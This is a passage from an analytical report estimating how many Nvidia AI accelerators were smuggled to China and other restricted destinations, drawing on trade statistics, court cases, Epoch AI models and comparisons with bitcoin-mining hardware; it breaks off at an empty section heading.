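Second-hand dealers would not normally have thousands of chips from a generation that Nvidia still sells, but sellers began offering them after the November rule restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that three people told CNBC an unusually large number of Nvidia chips had come up for sale. One of them, Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, and another source said sellers had proposed deals for thousands of B300s. One seller told GPU Mart that it was selling because of the rule. The two sources besides Duhamel said the chips had been meant for data centres that serve Chinese customers.

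This is the only sign of a lawful resale market with large quantities of current accelerators, but it has the same weakness as the Chinese listings. Several brokers may be offering the same lot, and the press reports do not name a buyer or give a sale price. The discount may be small. The hourly rent of a B300 fell by only about 7% between late October and late November, and Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that demand far exceeded supply.

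The chips' location also limits who can buy them. Data centres across Asia have lost Chinese customers and are trying to rent their spare capacity to American ones. If the surplus servers are in one of the Southeast Asian countries that the rule names, reselling them may also need a licence. But the price gap is now so wide that some sellers may be tempted to sell without one. A batch of 1,000 B300s that costs about $70 million at the ordinary price would fetch around $400 million in Shenzhen, if buyers there actually pay the traders' asking price.

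## Trade statistics and estimates of the total

Court papers and traders' claims describe particular deals. To estimate the size of the whole trade, analysts can use customs statistics, which may reveal shipments that investigators missed, or models that scale up from the known cases. With either method, a few uncertain assumptions can change the estimate severalfold.

### The gap in the Malaysian figures

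When a server travels from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. Economists compare such paired records to look for hidden trade. The method suits AI chips because the exporter and importer have different incentives to report accurately. An exporter of restricted servers in Malaysia may want to misstate the product or destination, but the Chinese importer, whose trade is legal in China, needs a proper import record to reclaim value-added tax.

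*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 11,300 eight-chip H100 servers, or 91,000 chips, at the $282,000 per server that Earthmade paid. If the importers declared B200 servers at their mid-2025 price in China, about $450,000 each, the same amount would cover 57,000 chips, with the computing power of about 130,000 H100s.

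Two innocent explanations are far too small to account for a sixfold difference. Import values normally include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but these rarely add more than a few per cent to the price of expensive electronics. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but this affects only the ends of a two-year period.

Differences in classification could explain more of the discrepancy. International customs codes have no separate entry for AI servers, which share a heading with laptops, and two customs offices can honestly file the same machine under different codes. For instance, if Malaysian exporters declared complete servers as computer parts, Malaysia would record the exports under a different code. A smuggler's false description would have the same effect, so the totals alone are not enough to tell honest differences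 from false declarations.

The most serious alternative explanation for the gap is that countries assign goods to trading partners differently. By convention, importing countries record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a server were built in Malaysia, sold to a dealer in Singapore and resold to China, China would record it as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia would record it as an export to Singapore. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor, Malaysia, in 2023, and that Supermicro's new plant there began shipping in late 2024, with capacity for up to 5,000 racks a month. Even at $100,000 a rack, a year's output at full capacity would be worth $6 billion. If a good part of that output went to China through dealers in other countries, and contained ordinary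 processors or the H20s that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until April 2025, it could account for much of the gap.

The same convention also complicates the smuggling explanation. China should count a server built in a Taiwanese factory and smuggled through Kuala Lumpur as Taiwanese, unless its papers gave Malaysia as the origin. The average declared price per machine would help settle the matter, since an ordinary server costs perhaps a tenth as much as one with eight accelerators.

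Even so, diversion probably accounts for a substantial part of the $3.2 billion. Malaysia was a declared stop for shipments in several prosecutions, and the Blackwell rack that reporters traced to Shanghai also passed through Malaysia. Gigabyte, which built it, now says it delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 as a sample unit, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Malaysian seizures also show how exports can go missing from the statistics. In October 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 AI servers, worth about $12.2 million, that someone had declared as electric components. The servers were in a free trade zone, where goods can change planes without entering the local market (Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026)). Tom's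 Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the value of all seizures linked to the same network at just over $25 million. That is less than 1% of the gap, although the two figures cover different periods.

Malaysia's GPU imports give a rough sense of proportion. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese data from a post on X that put these imports at $4.9 billion in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. The gap with China equals 28% of imports over those 16 months, and a smaller share over the full two years. The surge is weak evidence of smuggling by itself, because Malaysia was filling new data centres and many buyers were rushing to import chips before the AI Diffusion Rule, due to take effect in May 2025. The size of the surge is also uncertain. For March 2025, TrendForce puts Taiwan's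 exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* puts them at $1.87 billion, although both cite Taiwan's trade administration.

The $3.2 billion may also miss a good deal of smuggling. No gap appears in the trade figures if a smuggler describes the goods falsely on both the export and import declarations, or sends them through a third country without mentioning Malaysia.

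### Shipments that name the chip

Some traders name the chip on their customs papers, so researchers can search for those entries directly. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) combined Southeast Asian trade data with company records and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million.

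The average shipment was therefore worth $268,000, about the price of one H100 server. But one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If that trade is part of the $13.4 million, as seems likely, most of the other shipments were small, perhaps three or four H100s each. The $8.7 million would have bought roughly 250 to 350 H100s, similar to the largest single shipments in the American cases.

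C4ADS had to infer diversion from trade patterns because chips can pass through Vietnam legitimately. Vietnam has plants that test chips, and a chip may make more than one trip for testing before it reaches a customer. Some of the expensive shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and others had suspiciously round values. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the shipping records, but they do not prove that a given chip reached a prohibited user.

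C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. The government purchase records cover only six months, and the count omits any chip that these records or the university contracts describe only as "computer parts". The study also traces the owners of Megaspeed, but that part doesn't give a number of diverted chips.

*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner, used the same method and found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. The C4ADS total is about 20 times larger but equals only 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. Such searches can show that a route exists and carries small shipments, but they reveal little about large traders, who have the most reason to keep a chip's name off the paperwork.

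### Epoch AI's diversion estimate

Epoch AI published the most detailed model of the total in April 2026. It covers chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025 and leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The model estimates the total in two ways, from chips leaving lawful supply chains and from chips on sale in China.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up 89% of that computing power. Epoch AI counts the Supermicro servers as about 80,000 chips and 141,000 H100e, and the 50,000 chips missing at Megaspeed as 111,000 H100e. The Supermicro count implies a price of only $31,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Server prices suggest a lower count of 40,000 to 71,000 chips.

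Epoch AI then discounts the list, because few of the allegations have been proved and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers were diverted in the Supermicro case, and anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, with a plausible range of 61% to 94%. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 150,000 H100e, a little over half the original total.

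The last step is to divide the amount of smuggling found by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators and reporters have found. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, which would make the true total four times the amount found. It gives a 90% chance that the rate lies between 10% and 80%, though a footnote puts the top of the range at 60%. The resulting estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

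Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI uses rates for other crimes. It cites 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and considers these better guides than the rate for drug smuggling because chip smuggling leaves financial records. Once investigators catch a repeat offender, they can also reconstruct earlier deals, as they did from Earthmade's bank records and emails, whereas a drug seizure usually reveals less about previous shipments.

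That argument is reasonable for schemes with invoices, American suppliers and bank transfers, but weaker for an Asian dealer who pays through Hong Kong and whose suppliers keep poor records. A single rate also hides the difference between large and small schemes. An operation that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers attracts attention from suppliers, banks and rivals, but a trader who sells 50 chips a month may never attract any.

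Suppose that investigators have found 80% of the trade by volume in schemes as large as Supermicro's and Megaspeed's, but only 10% of the rest. The discounted allegations would imply a total of about 390,000 H100e, with about 160,000 from the giant schemes and 230,000 from smaller ones. Small and medium-sized schemes would account for nearly 60% of the total, although they make up only about a tenth of the allegations. These two rates are invented for illustration, but they are no harder to defend than a uniform 25%, and they imply a very different market.

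### The resale estimate and the blend

For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. It assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, following Grunewald and Fist, and 20 to 200 in 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It also assumes each seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For months when Nvidia could not sell the H20, it raises the upper figure to 40,000 to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era.

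The middle of the 2024 ranges, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, gives roughly 120,000 chips. The low ends, 38 sellers with 204 chips each, give under 8,000, and the high ends, 150 sellers with 12,000 each, give 1.8 million. Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and collects the results. In each run, sellers share good and bad years but also vary individually, which keeps the estimated range from being far too wide or too narrow.

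Epoch AI assumes that sellers and brokers handle about 82% of the chips, so it scales its resale estimate up to cover buyers who arrange their own imports. The scaled estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The estimate's main weakness is double counting, which also affects the online listings. A chip that passes through two dealers before it reaches a user can be counted twice. The number of sellers comes from shops and online accounts that reporters found, and the sales per seller come partly from the sellers' own claims. The estimate could also be too low if the largest sellers never deal with reporters.

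Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion, and obtains a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because an extreme draw from one estimate is usually paired with a more ordinary draw from the other. It also raises the median because both distributions have long tails of high values, which is why the blended median is close to the resale figure even though the diversion estimate has more weight.

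Averaging the two estimates makes sense if their errors are unrelated. The errors may be partly shared, because both estimates rely on some of the same cases and newspaper reports, and the sellers' market includes servers from the large diversion schemes. The fairly close agreement between 530,000 and 700,000 is therefore modest support for the total. Either median could have been twice or half as high under inputs that Epoch AI considers plausible.

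### How the detection rate moves the total

The table divides the alleged total by three detection rates, before and after the discounts. The last column adds the resale estimate of 700,000 H100e, with assumed weights of 60% on diversion and 40% on resale.

| Detection rate | Allegations at face value (282,000 H100e) | After discounts (about 150,000 H100e) | After discounts, blended with resale |
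|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million | 1.2 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 | 640,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 | 390,000 |

The middle row is close to Epoch AI's published medians, and the third column nearly reproduces its range of 180,000 to 1.6 million for diversion. Most of the uncertainty in the diversion estimate therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe. The blended estimate varies less because the resale estimate does not depend on that rate, but the resale estimate is only as reliable as the seller counts behind it.

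The true total is more likely than not above 300,000 H100e, given the number of sellers and the size of the trade gap, but Epoch AI's own figures do not support its view that this is "almost certain". If Megaspeed diverted nothing and Supermicro's pass-through company sent on only half of its servers, the alleged diversion falls to about 80,000 H100e after the 80% accuracy discount. The total then exceeds 300,000 only if the detection rate is below about 27%.

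### The other estimates and the outlook for 2026

In 2025 Grunewald and Fist simulated two grey-market routes for 2024: shell companies that forwarded small volumes of chips from resellers, and front data centres that bought chips in bulk and forwarded a portion. Their median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also report that a Chinese start-up founder estimated there were more than 100,000 H100s in China in 2024, which fits their median but is one person's impression.

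*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, extends that estimate to 2025, with a median of 312,000 H100e for the year. The Supermicro indictment alone raised the simulation's estimate by 30%, from 240,000, and another case of that size could do so again.

The figures below are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI converted Grunewald and Fist's chip estimates into H100 equivalents (H100e), and put ChinaTalk's chip and H100e estimates into a common format.

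| Period and unit | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | Adopts Grunewald and Fist's figure | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025, chips | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | About 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
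| Both years, H100e | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates differ more in the kind of chip they assume than in the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes about 83% of the 2024 chips were H100s or H200s, while Grunewald and Fist assume about 67% and include more A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were B200s or B300s. ChinaTalk counted each chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100.

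Estimates of smuggled chips are easy to confuse because some count chips and others count H100 equivalents (H100e). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That is close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips, but also to ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e, which represents fewer chips. The three estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk built on Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from them.

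None of the three gives a figure for 2026. Epoch AI says the outlook is unclear because Washington has loosened the rules on paper and several large smuggling operations have been disrupted. Shenzhen prices have risen since April, but strong demand could have caused that without any fall in shipments. Supply may tighten, since Nvidia has told manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post.

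Smugglers could move fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 and still deliver as much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that they moved 280,000 chips in 2025. If they moved half as many in 2026, and all 140,000 were B300s, the chips would amount to about 490,000 H100e, slightly more than the 2025 total.

### The share of world stock

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and its interval runs from roughly 1.5% to 8%. The share depends on the estimate of the world total. Epoch AI put that total above 15 million H100e in January 2026 (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026)), and ChinaTalk later used an updated figure of 20 million. Analysts estimate the world total from chip companies' sales, which already include chips that were later smuggled, so adding the smuggled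 chips would count them twice.

The smuggled share of computing power is much larger for China, but it depends on what is counted. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power in the country. ChinaTalk also counts about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, which raises its total to 2.8 million and lowers the smuggled share to about 16%. It estimates that China smuggled in about as much computing power as it bought lawfully from foreign companies, roughly 450,000 H100e of each. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China, so anyone using that database has to add them.

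Chips already smuggled quickly become a smaller share of the world total as new chips are sold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even at the lower rate, a world stock of 20 million H100e would grow to about 50 million by the end of 2026, and the chips smuggled through 2025 would be just over 1% of it.

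### From a national total to one buyer's lot

The total is most useful for showing that overall supply was large enough for a rich Chinese buyer to buy several thousand chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, about 770 smuggled chips entered China on an average day in 2025. At that rate, 1,000 chips arrived in less than a day and a half, and 10,000 in about two weeks. If half the chips were B200s or B300s, the newest generation then on sale, nearly 400 of those arrived each day.

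Epoch AI's estimated total of 466,000 chips is weak evidence of whether any one buyer acquired enough for a large cluster. The chips could have filled 93 data centres with 5,000 each, or gone to more than 7,000 buyers who each took eight servers. Epoch AI drew its resale evidence from sellers, so its model contains no information on who ended up with the machines. ChinaTalk also questions how much of the smuggled hardware can be used in large clusters without Nvidia's support.

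The assumptions about individual sellers relate more directly to lot size. The assumed range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller equals 17 to 1,000 a month, with a middle value of about 130, or 16 servers. A buyer who bought a typical seller's whole supply would need about eight months to collect 1,000 chips, while the largest sellers could supply that many in a month. A buyer could also order from several sellers, but if they share one supplier, the extra orders would not bring extra chips.

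The total also depends on where the chips were going. Epoch AI counts only chips that reached China, where buyers have billions of dollars to spend, established dealers and a local market in which resale is legal. The 3% share gives an idea of how much smugglers moved for customers who could pay, but it is not evidence that buyers without those advantages could have obtained the same quantities.

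## What is known of supply to Russia, Iran and weakly governed territories

The best-documented large delivery of accelerators to a restricted country other than China went to Russia in 2024. It involved about as many chips as Earthmade, the larger of the small American traders, allegedly handled in two years. The evidence on Iran and North Korea comes mostly from officials and intelligence analysts, who seldom name specific chips and never say how many. For places that no state fully controls, the useful records are about bitcoin-mining machines.

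### Dell servers for Russia

Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August 2024. *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, a Bloomberg investigation (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024), found the shipments in data from trade-tracking firms. The data specify the processors in 998 of the servers, all of them H100s. Each server, a PowerEdge XE9680, holds eight accelerators, so the 998 contained about 8,000 H100s. The other 113 may have held Nvidia or AMD chips, and would bring the total to about 8,900 accelerators.

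The shipments were worth $300 million, or $270,000 a server, slightly less than the $282,000 Earthmade paid in Los Angeles. The similar price makes it likely that the records describe real eight-chip machines. It also means that, on paper, Shreya charged little or no smuggler's premium. The shipments averaged about 1,800 chips a month, compared with roughly 500 for Earthmade.

Papers for at least 834 of the servers listed Malaysia as the country of origin. Indian import data show that 1,407 servers of the same model arrived from Malaysia from March to August 2024, 296 more than Shreya sent to Russia. Those extra machines, with about 2,400 chips, may have stayed in India. The Russian importers were two trading companies, Main Chain and I.S. Nobody has published the names of the final users, so the number of buyers is as uncertain as in the Supermicro case.

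Indian authorities considered Shreya's exports legal, so the company did not have to hide them. The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* explains how the drug maker entered this business. Shreya had borrowed $86 million from Promsvyazbank, a Moscow bank that later became the main financier of Russia's arms industry, and in 2022–23 the bank still accounted for 85% of its 7.6 billion rupees in liabilities. Shreya began shipping computer hardware to Russia in September 2022. The debt gave it a reason to please Moscow, and perhaps an easier way to settle payments, though neither account claims that Russia paid for servers by forgiving debt.

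The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Shreya on 30 October 2024, three days after the Bloomberg article, but described a much smaller trade than Bloomberg had. OFAC (2024) said Shreya had sent Russia hundreds of shipments since 2023, including AI servers, worth "tens of millions of dollars" in total. At Earthmade's price, that would buy about 70 to 350 servers, or at most 2,800 chips. OFAC may have counted only what it could prove, or the trade data may contain duplicate entries. The ordinary unit price favours Bloomberg's count, but duplicate entries would not change that price. The safest reading is that Russia obtained thousands of H100s through Shreya, and possibly as many as 8,900.

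### Russia since 2024

No comparable delivery to Russia has become public since then. Shreya was still on the sanctions list at the end of 2025, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, and Indian exporters now have a clear warning. But The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that Russian customs data for 2025, which might have revealed a successor, lack 180 categories of high-tech goods that earlier data included, mainly in electronics and industrial manufacturing. If servers are among them, a delivery like Shreya's would have to be traced through the exporting country's records.

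Those records have gaps too. The KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks the goods that Russia's war industry most needs. Its *CHP Q2 2026 Report* (2026) has no data from the United Arab Emirates and only partial data from Hong Kong, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Thailand and Vietnam, but the institute estimates that the report covers 97% to 98% of Russia's imports. Russia imported $8.8 billion of goods for military production in the first ten months of 2023, according to a Senate report cited by Gerut (2026) in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. At that rate, the missing 2% to 3% of a year's imports would be worth $210 million to $320 million, enough to include another supplier on Shreya's scale.

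Most of the evidence on Russian chip smuggling concerns parts cheaper than AI chips. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American in origin, and these are largely ordinary chips sold by the million. KSE Institute (2026) concludes that export controls have cut Russia's imports of critical goods considerably, and that China is by far the most important route around them. An H100 server is harder to get than a microcontroller, but Russian buyers already have trading companies and payment channels they could use to buy one. The Insider has traced server parts through shell companies to large Russian technology firms.

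### Iran: purchases without a count

Iranian officials say openly that they have bought accelerators, or at least graphics processors (GPUs). Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, said his office spent a significant part of its budget for the Iranian year 1403, which ended in March 2025, on GPUs. According to CISTC's *VP*, an account from an Iranian government science body, 12 universities and nearly 20 companies were already connected to the AI platform his office set up. Afshin first promised a national "GPU farm" for April or May 2025. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* later reported that the equipment had been obtained and the farm would open after a short delay.

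None of these statements specifies a model or a number. "GPU" can mean an H100 or a gaming card that costs a twentieth as much, and Afshin had reason to make the purchase sound impressive. Iran International quotes him as saying that Iran "has already obtained this technology", in reference to whether sanctions would stop the project. Whatever he bought may no longer be intact. The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes* reports that a US-Israeli strike in April 2026 hit the data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supported the national AI platform.

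Iran's AI budget roughly limits how many chips it can buy. Iranian leaders spoke of investing $20 billion in AI but earmarked only $115 million, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). The newspaper also reports, without naming a source, that Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for Nvidia chips. At three times Earthmade's price, the entire $115 million would buy about 136 H100 servers, or 1,100 chips. A security service could have a separate budget, but Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that Iran could smuggle only "small batches of legacy chips".

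Iran's earlier record fits his judgement. Its Simurgh supercomputer, described in DCD's *Iran launches its most powerful supercomputer, built with black market tech*, had a claimed speed of 0.56 petaflops (560 trillion calculations a second). One or two eight-chip H100 servers have a similar peak speed in the high-precision arithmetic that engineers usually use to rate supercomputers.

No public American prosecution appears to involve accelerators bound for Iran. Cases over other computer equipment give a better idea of how much freight can get through. BIS announced an indictment in 2020 over computer servers that reached or nearly reached Iran between 2013 and 2017. The largest quantity is alleged in the case of Jamshid Ghomi, who heads a computer-networking company in Tehran and lives in California. Agents arrested him on 3 June 2026. The US Justice Department's *CEO of Iran Tech Company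 Arrested on Federal Charge* alleges that he smuggled more than 250 tonnes of networking equipment into Iran through Dubai between 2014 and 2018. ABC News (2026) reported that he did not enter a plea at his first court appearance.

250 tonnes is the weight of at least 1,600 eight-chip servers, but Ghomi's company sold only a little over $10 million of goods a year. That would buy about 35 H100 servers, or 280 chips, at the ordinary price, or about 95 chips at three times that price. If the allegations are true, Iranian importers could bring in goods weighing as much as a large cluster, but nothing in the case indicates that a private dealer there could finance one.

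### North Korea: old chips and one anonymous source

The only named accelerator in North Korean hands is Nvidia's Tesla P100, a data-centre chip from 2016 with about a fiftieth of the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic. *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, cites a finding by the Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean state think tank, that North Korea uses the P100, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2070 gaming card and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820 phone processor. The think tank also reported that North Korea obtains controlled graphics cards through illicit networks in countries such as China. A thousand P100s would do roughly the work of 20 H100s, but the report gives no quantities for any of the chips.

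A source in China told Daily NK, a Seoul news site with informants in the region, that powerful North Korean agencies were ordering top-of-the-line GPUs despite prices of tens of thousands of dollars each, and that traders smuggled sanctioned goods across the Chinese border. Those prices suggest data-centre chips, but the claim comes from one anonymous source who did not specify the model or quantity.

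North Korea could afford far more chips than these accounts describe. It stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the international monitoring team that ISW cites. At ordinary prices outside China, that sum would buy about 27,000 to 32,000 B300s. In November 2026 Shenzhen traders were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight of them, and at that price it would buy about 4,700 to 5,300. The regime also needs the money for fuel and weapons, and some of its computing may not require smuggled chips. Hi-Tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services* summarises a warning from 38 North, a research programme on the country, that North Korea can rent capacity from cloud companies. Renting leaves no accelerators in the country to be found.

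### Where nobody has looked

Myanmar has areas controlled by armed groups and compounds where criminals run online fraud on an industrial scale. None of the works cited here looked for accelerators there, or in Libya, Abkhazia, Transnistria, Somalia, Yemen or Syria, so they provide no evidence on whether accelerators have reached these places.

The usual methods of tracing chips would work badly in weakly governed territories. Customs statistics are poor or missing, courts seldom publish papers, and local governments do not post tenders for Nvidia chips as Chinese universities do. American prosecutors could still find a seller in the United States who had shipped to such a place, but all six Nvidia cases described earlier are mainly about China. That is slight evidence against large purchases from American dealers and almost none against purchases in Dubai or Shenzhen.

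| Place | Who looked, and for what | Accelerators on record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Bloomberg and OFAC, for restricted servers | About 8,000 H100s confirmed by specification data, April to August 2024 | Found; later data incomplete |
| Iran | Officials describing their own purchases; US prosecutors pursuing other equipment | GPUs of unknown type and number | Probably some; quantity unknown |
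| North Korea | South Korean analysts; Daily NK | P100s, number unknown | Old chips reported; newer ones unconfirmed |
| Libya, Abkhazia, Transnistria | Police, journalists and researchers, for mining machines | None reported | Not searched for accelerators |
| Myanmar, Somalia, Yemen, Syria | Nobody in the works cited | None reported | Not searched |

Police in Libya and Abkhazia have raided buildings full of computers, but the raids are weak evidence even of what the searched sites contained. An officer who found a rack of graphics processors in a mining hall could easily record it as mining equipment, since people have used such processors to mine cryptocurrency for years.

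### Mining machines as a comparison

A bitcoin-mining machine is a specialised computer that earns newly created coins by doing calculations for the bitcoin network. Like AI servers, these machines need electricity and cooling, and many have reached places with weak governments.

| Place and date | Machines | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Zliten, Libya, 2023 | 100,000, according to a police colonel | Police arrested about 50 Chinese nationals |
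| Misrata, Libya, 2023 | 74 | Ten Chinese operators |
| Benghazi, Libya, April 2024 | More than 1,000 | Earned about $45,000 a month |
| Abkhazia, from the start of 2024 | More than 600 | Police seizures at several sites |
| Kutol, Abkhazia | 49 | Illegal connection to the grid |

The Zliten figure, from Libya Alahrar's *Over 100,000 devices for illegal mining cryptocurrency seized in Libya*, is almost certainly too high. Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia* gives a total of about 162 kilowatts for the 49 machines at Kutol, or 3.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 100,000 machines would draw 330 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces. All of Libya mined about 0.6% of the world's bitcoin in 2021, according to CSIS's *Blame It on the Bitcoin*. At common estimates of the industry's electricity use, that share implies around 60 to 90 megawatts. The colonel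 may have counted components or guessed.

The Benghazi count, reported by The Libya Observer, is more believable. A thousand machines of the Kutol type would draw 3.3 megawatts, enough to run about 2,400 H100s with their servers and cooling. Somebody in eastern Libya therefore found a building and a power supply of that size, despite the country's regular power cuts, and ran the machines until the authorities raided the site.

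RUSI's *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, by Neil Barnett, reports that Goweb International, an offshore company under Russian management, spent $8.7 million on cryptocurrency mining equipment for delivery to Transnistria in January 2018. The company claimed on its website to have 40 megawatts of capacity, enough to power about 28,000 H100s. Barnett also notes that the territory's cheap power depended on free Russian gas, which stopped flowing through Ukraine at the start of 2025. For Iran, DCD's *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system* mentions a long history of smuggling computers for cryptocurrency mining but gives no count. The works cited here contain no figures for Myanmar.

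Mining machines are much easier to obtain than accelerators. They need no export licence comparable to the one for AI chips, although general sanctions still restrict trade with places such as Iran. Several manufacturers make them, most of them Chinese, and there is a large second-hand market. A machine costs from a few hundred dollars used to several thousand new, so the 49 machines at Kutol were probably worth less than one H100 server. Mining machines are also small enough to hide in a car, whereas an eight-chip server weighs as much as two adults. Caucasian Knot's *Sochi customs officers prevent smuggling of mining equipment to Abkhazia* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Russian customs officers found mining machines hidden in two cars bound for Abkhazia, which bans their import until the end of 2026.

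Mining also needs much less networking than training a large AI model. Each mining machine makes its guesses independently and exchanges very little data, so a slow internet connection is enough, and a power cut loses only the hours the machine is off. Training splits one calculation across hundreds or thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results over fast links. The buyer therefore needs specialised switches and cables, and one faulty server can halt the whole job. Running a finished model is less demanding, since many models fit on a single server.

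Mining also gains far more from cheap electricity than AI computing does. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a 3.3-kilowatt mining machine uses about $2,900 of power a year, comparable to the price of the machine. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about $1,200 a year, or 3.5% of its $35,000 purchase price. Free or stolen power can make a losing mine profitable, but it saves the owner of an accelerator very little. Cheap power is probably a large part of why miners went to Transnistria and Libya, and there is no similar reason to expect accelerators to be sent there.

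### Demand, payment and delivery

The documented demand for accelerators outside China comes from governments and from companies in countries with working governments. In weakly governed territories, the documented demand is for bitcoin mining machines, which earn money without customers because the bitcoin network pays whoever does the calculations. An accelerator earns money only if its owner can rent it out or has their own work for it. An armed group or scam operation might have such work, but nobody has documented one buying accelerators for it.

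Payment may be a greater obstacle than transport. Russian importers obtained $300 million worth of servers in five months, but they bought from a company with long-standing financial ties to Moscow. The largest documented hardware purchase for a breakaway territory is Goweb's, for $8.7 million. Goweb paid through ABLV, a Latvian bank that the US Treasury accused of "institutionalized money laundering" the following month. Today the same sum would buy about 31 H100 servers, or 250 chips, at the ordinary price, and about 80 chips at three times that price. A buyer of 1,000 H100s would need at least $35 million and a seller willing to accept it from the buyer's bank or cryptocurrency wallet.

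A thousand H100s in eight-chip servers weigh 16 to 19 tonnes, a small fraction of the weight Ghomi allegedly moved through Dubai. Libyan officials have found smuggled mining machines on a flight into Misrata, so ordinary commercial transport reaches at least some of these places. Getting servers to the border looks easier than finding a willing seller. The newest chip in any documented delivery outside China is the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

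## Inspections, tracking and how long diversion goes unnoticed

A large order of AI servers usually goes through at least one check. The server maker reviews the customer before selling, and for bigger orders company staff may visit the building where the machines are supposed to run. Customs officers can open crates at a port or airport, and US officials sometimes visit the buyer after delivery. Lot size depends partly on how much these checks catch and how late, because a successful scheme tends to keep shipping until somebody stops it.

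### What the checks caught and missed

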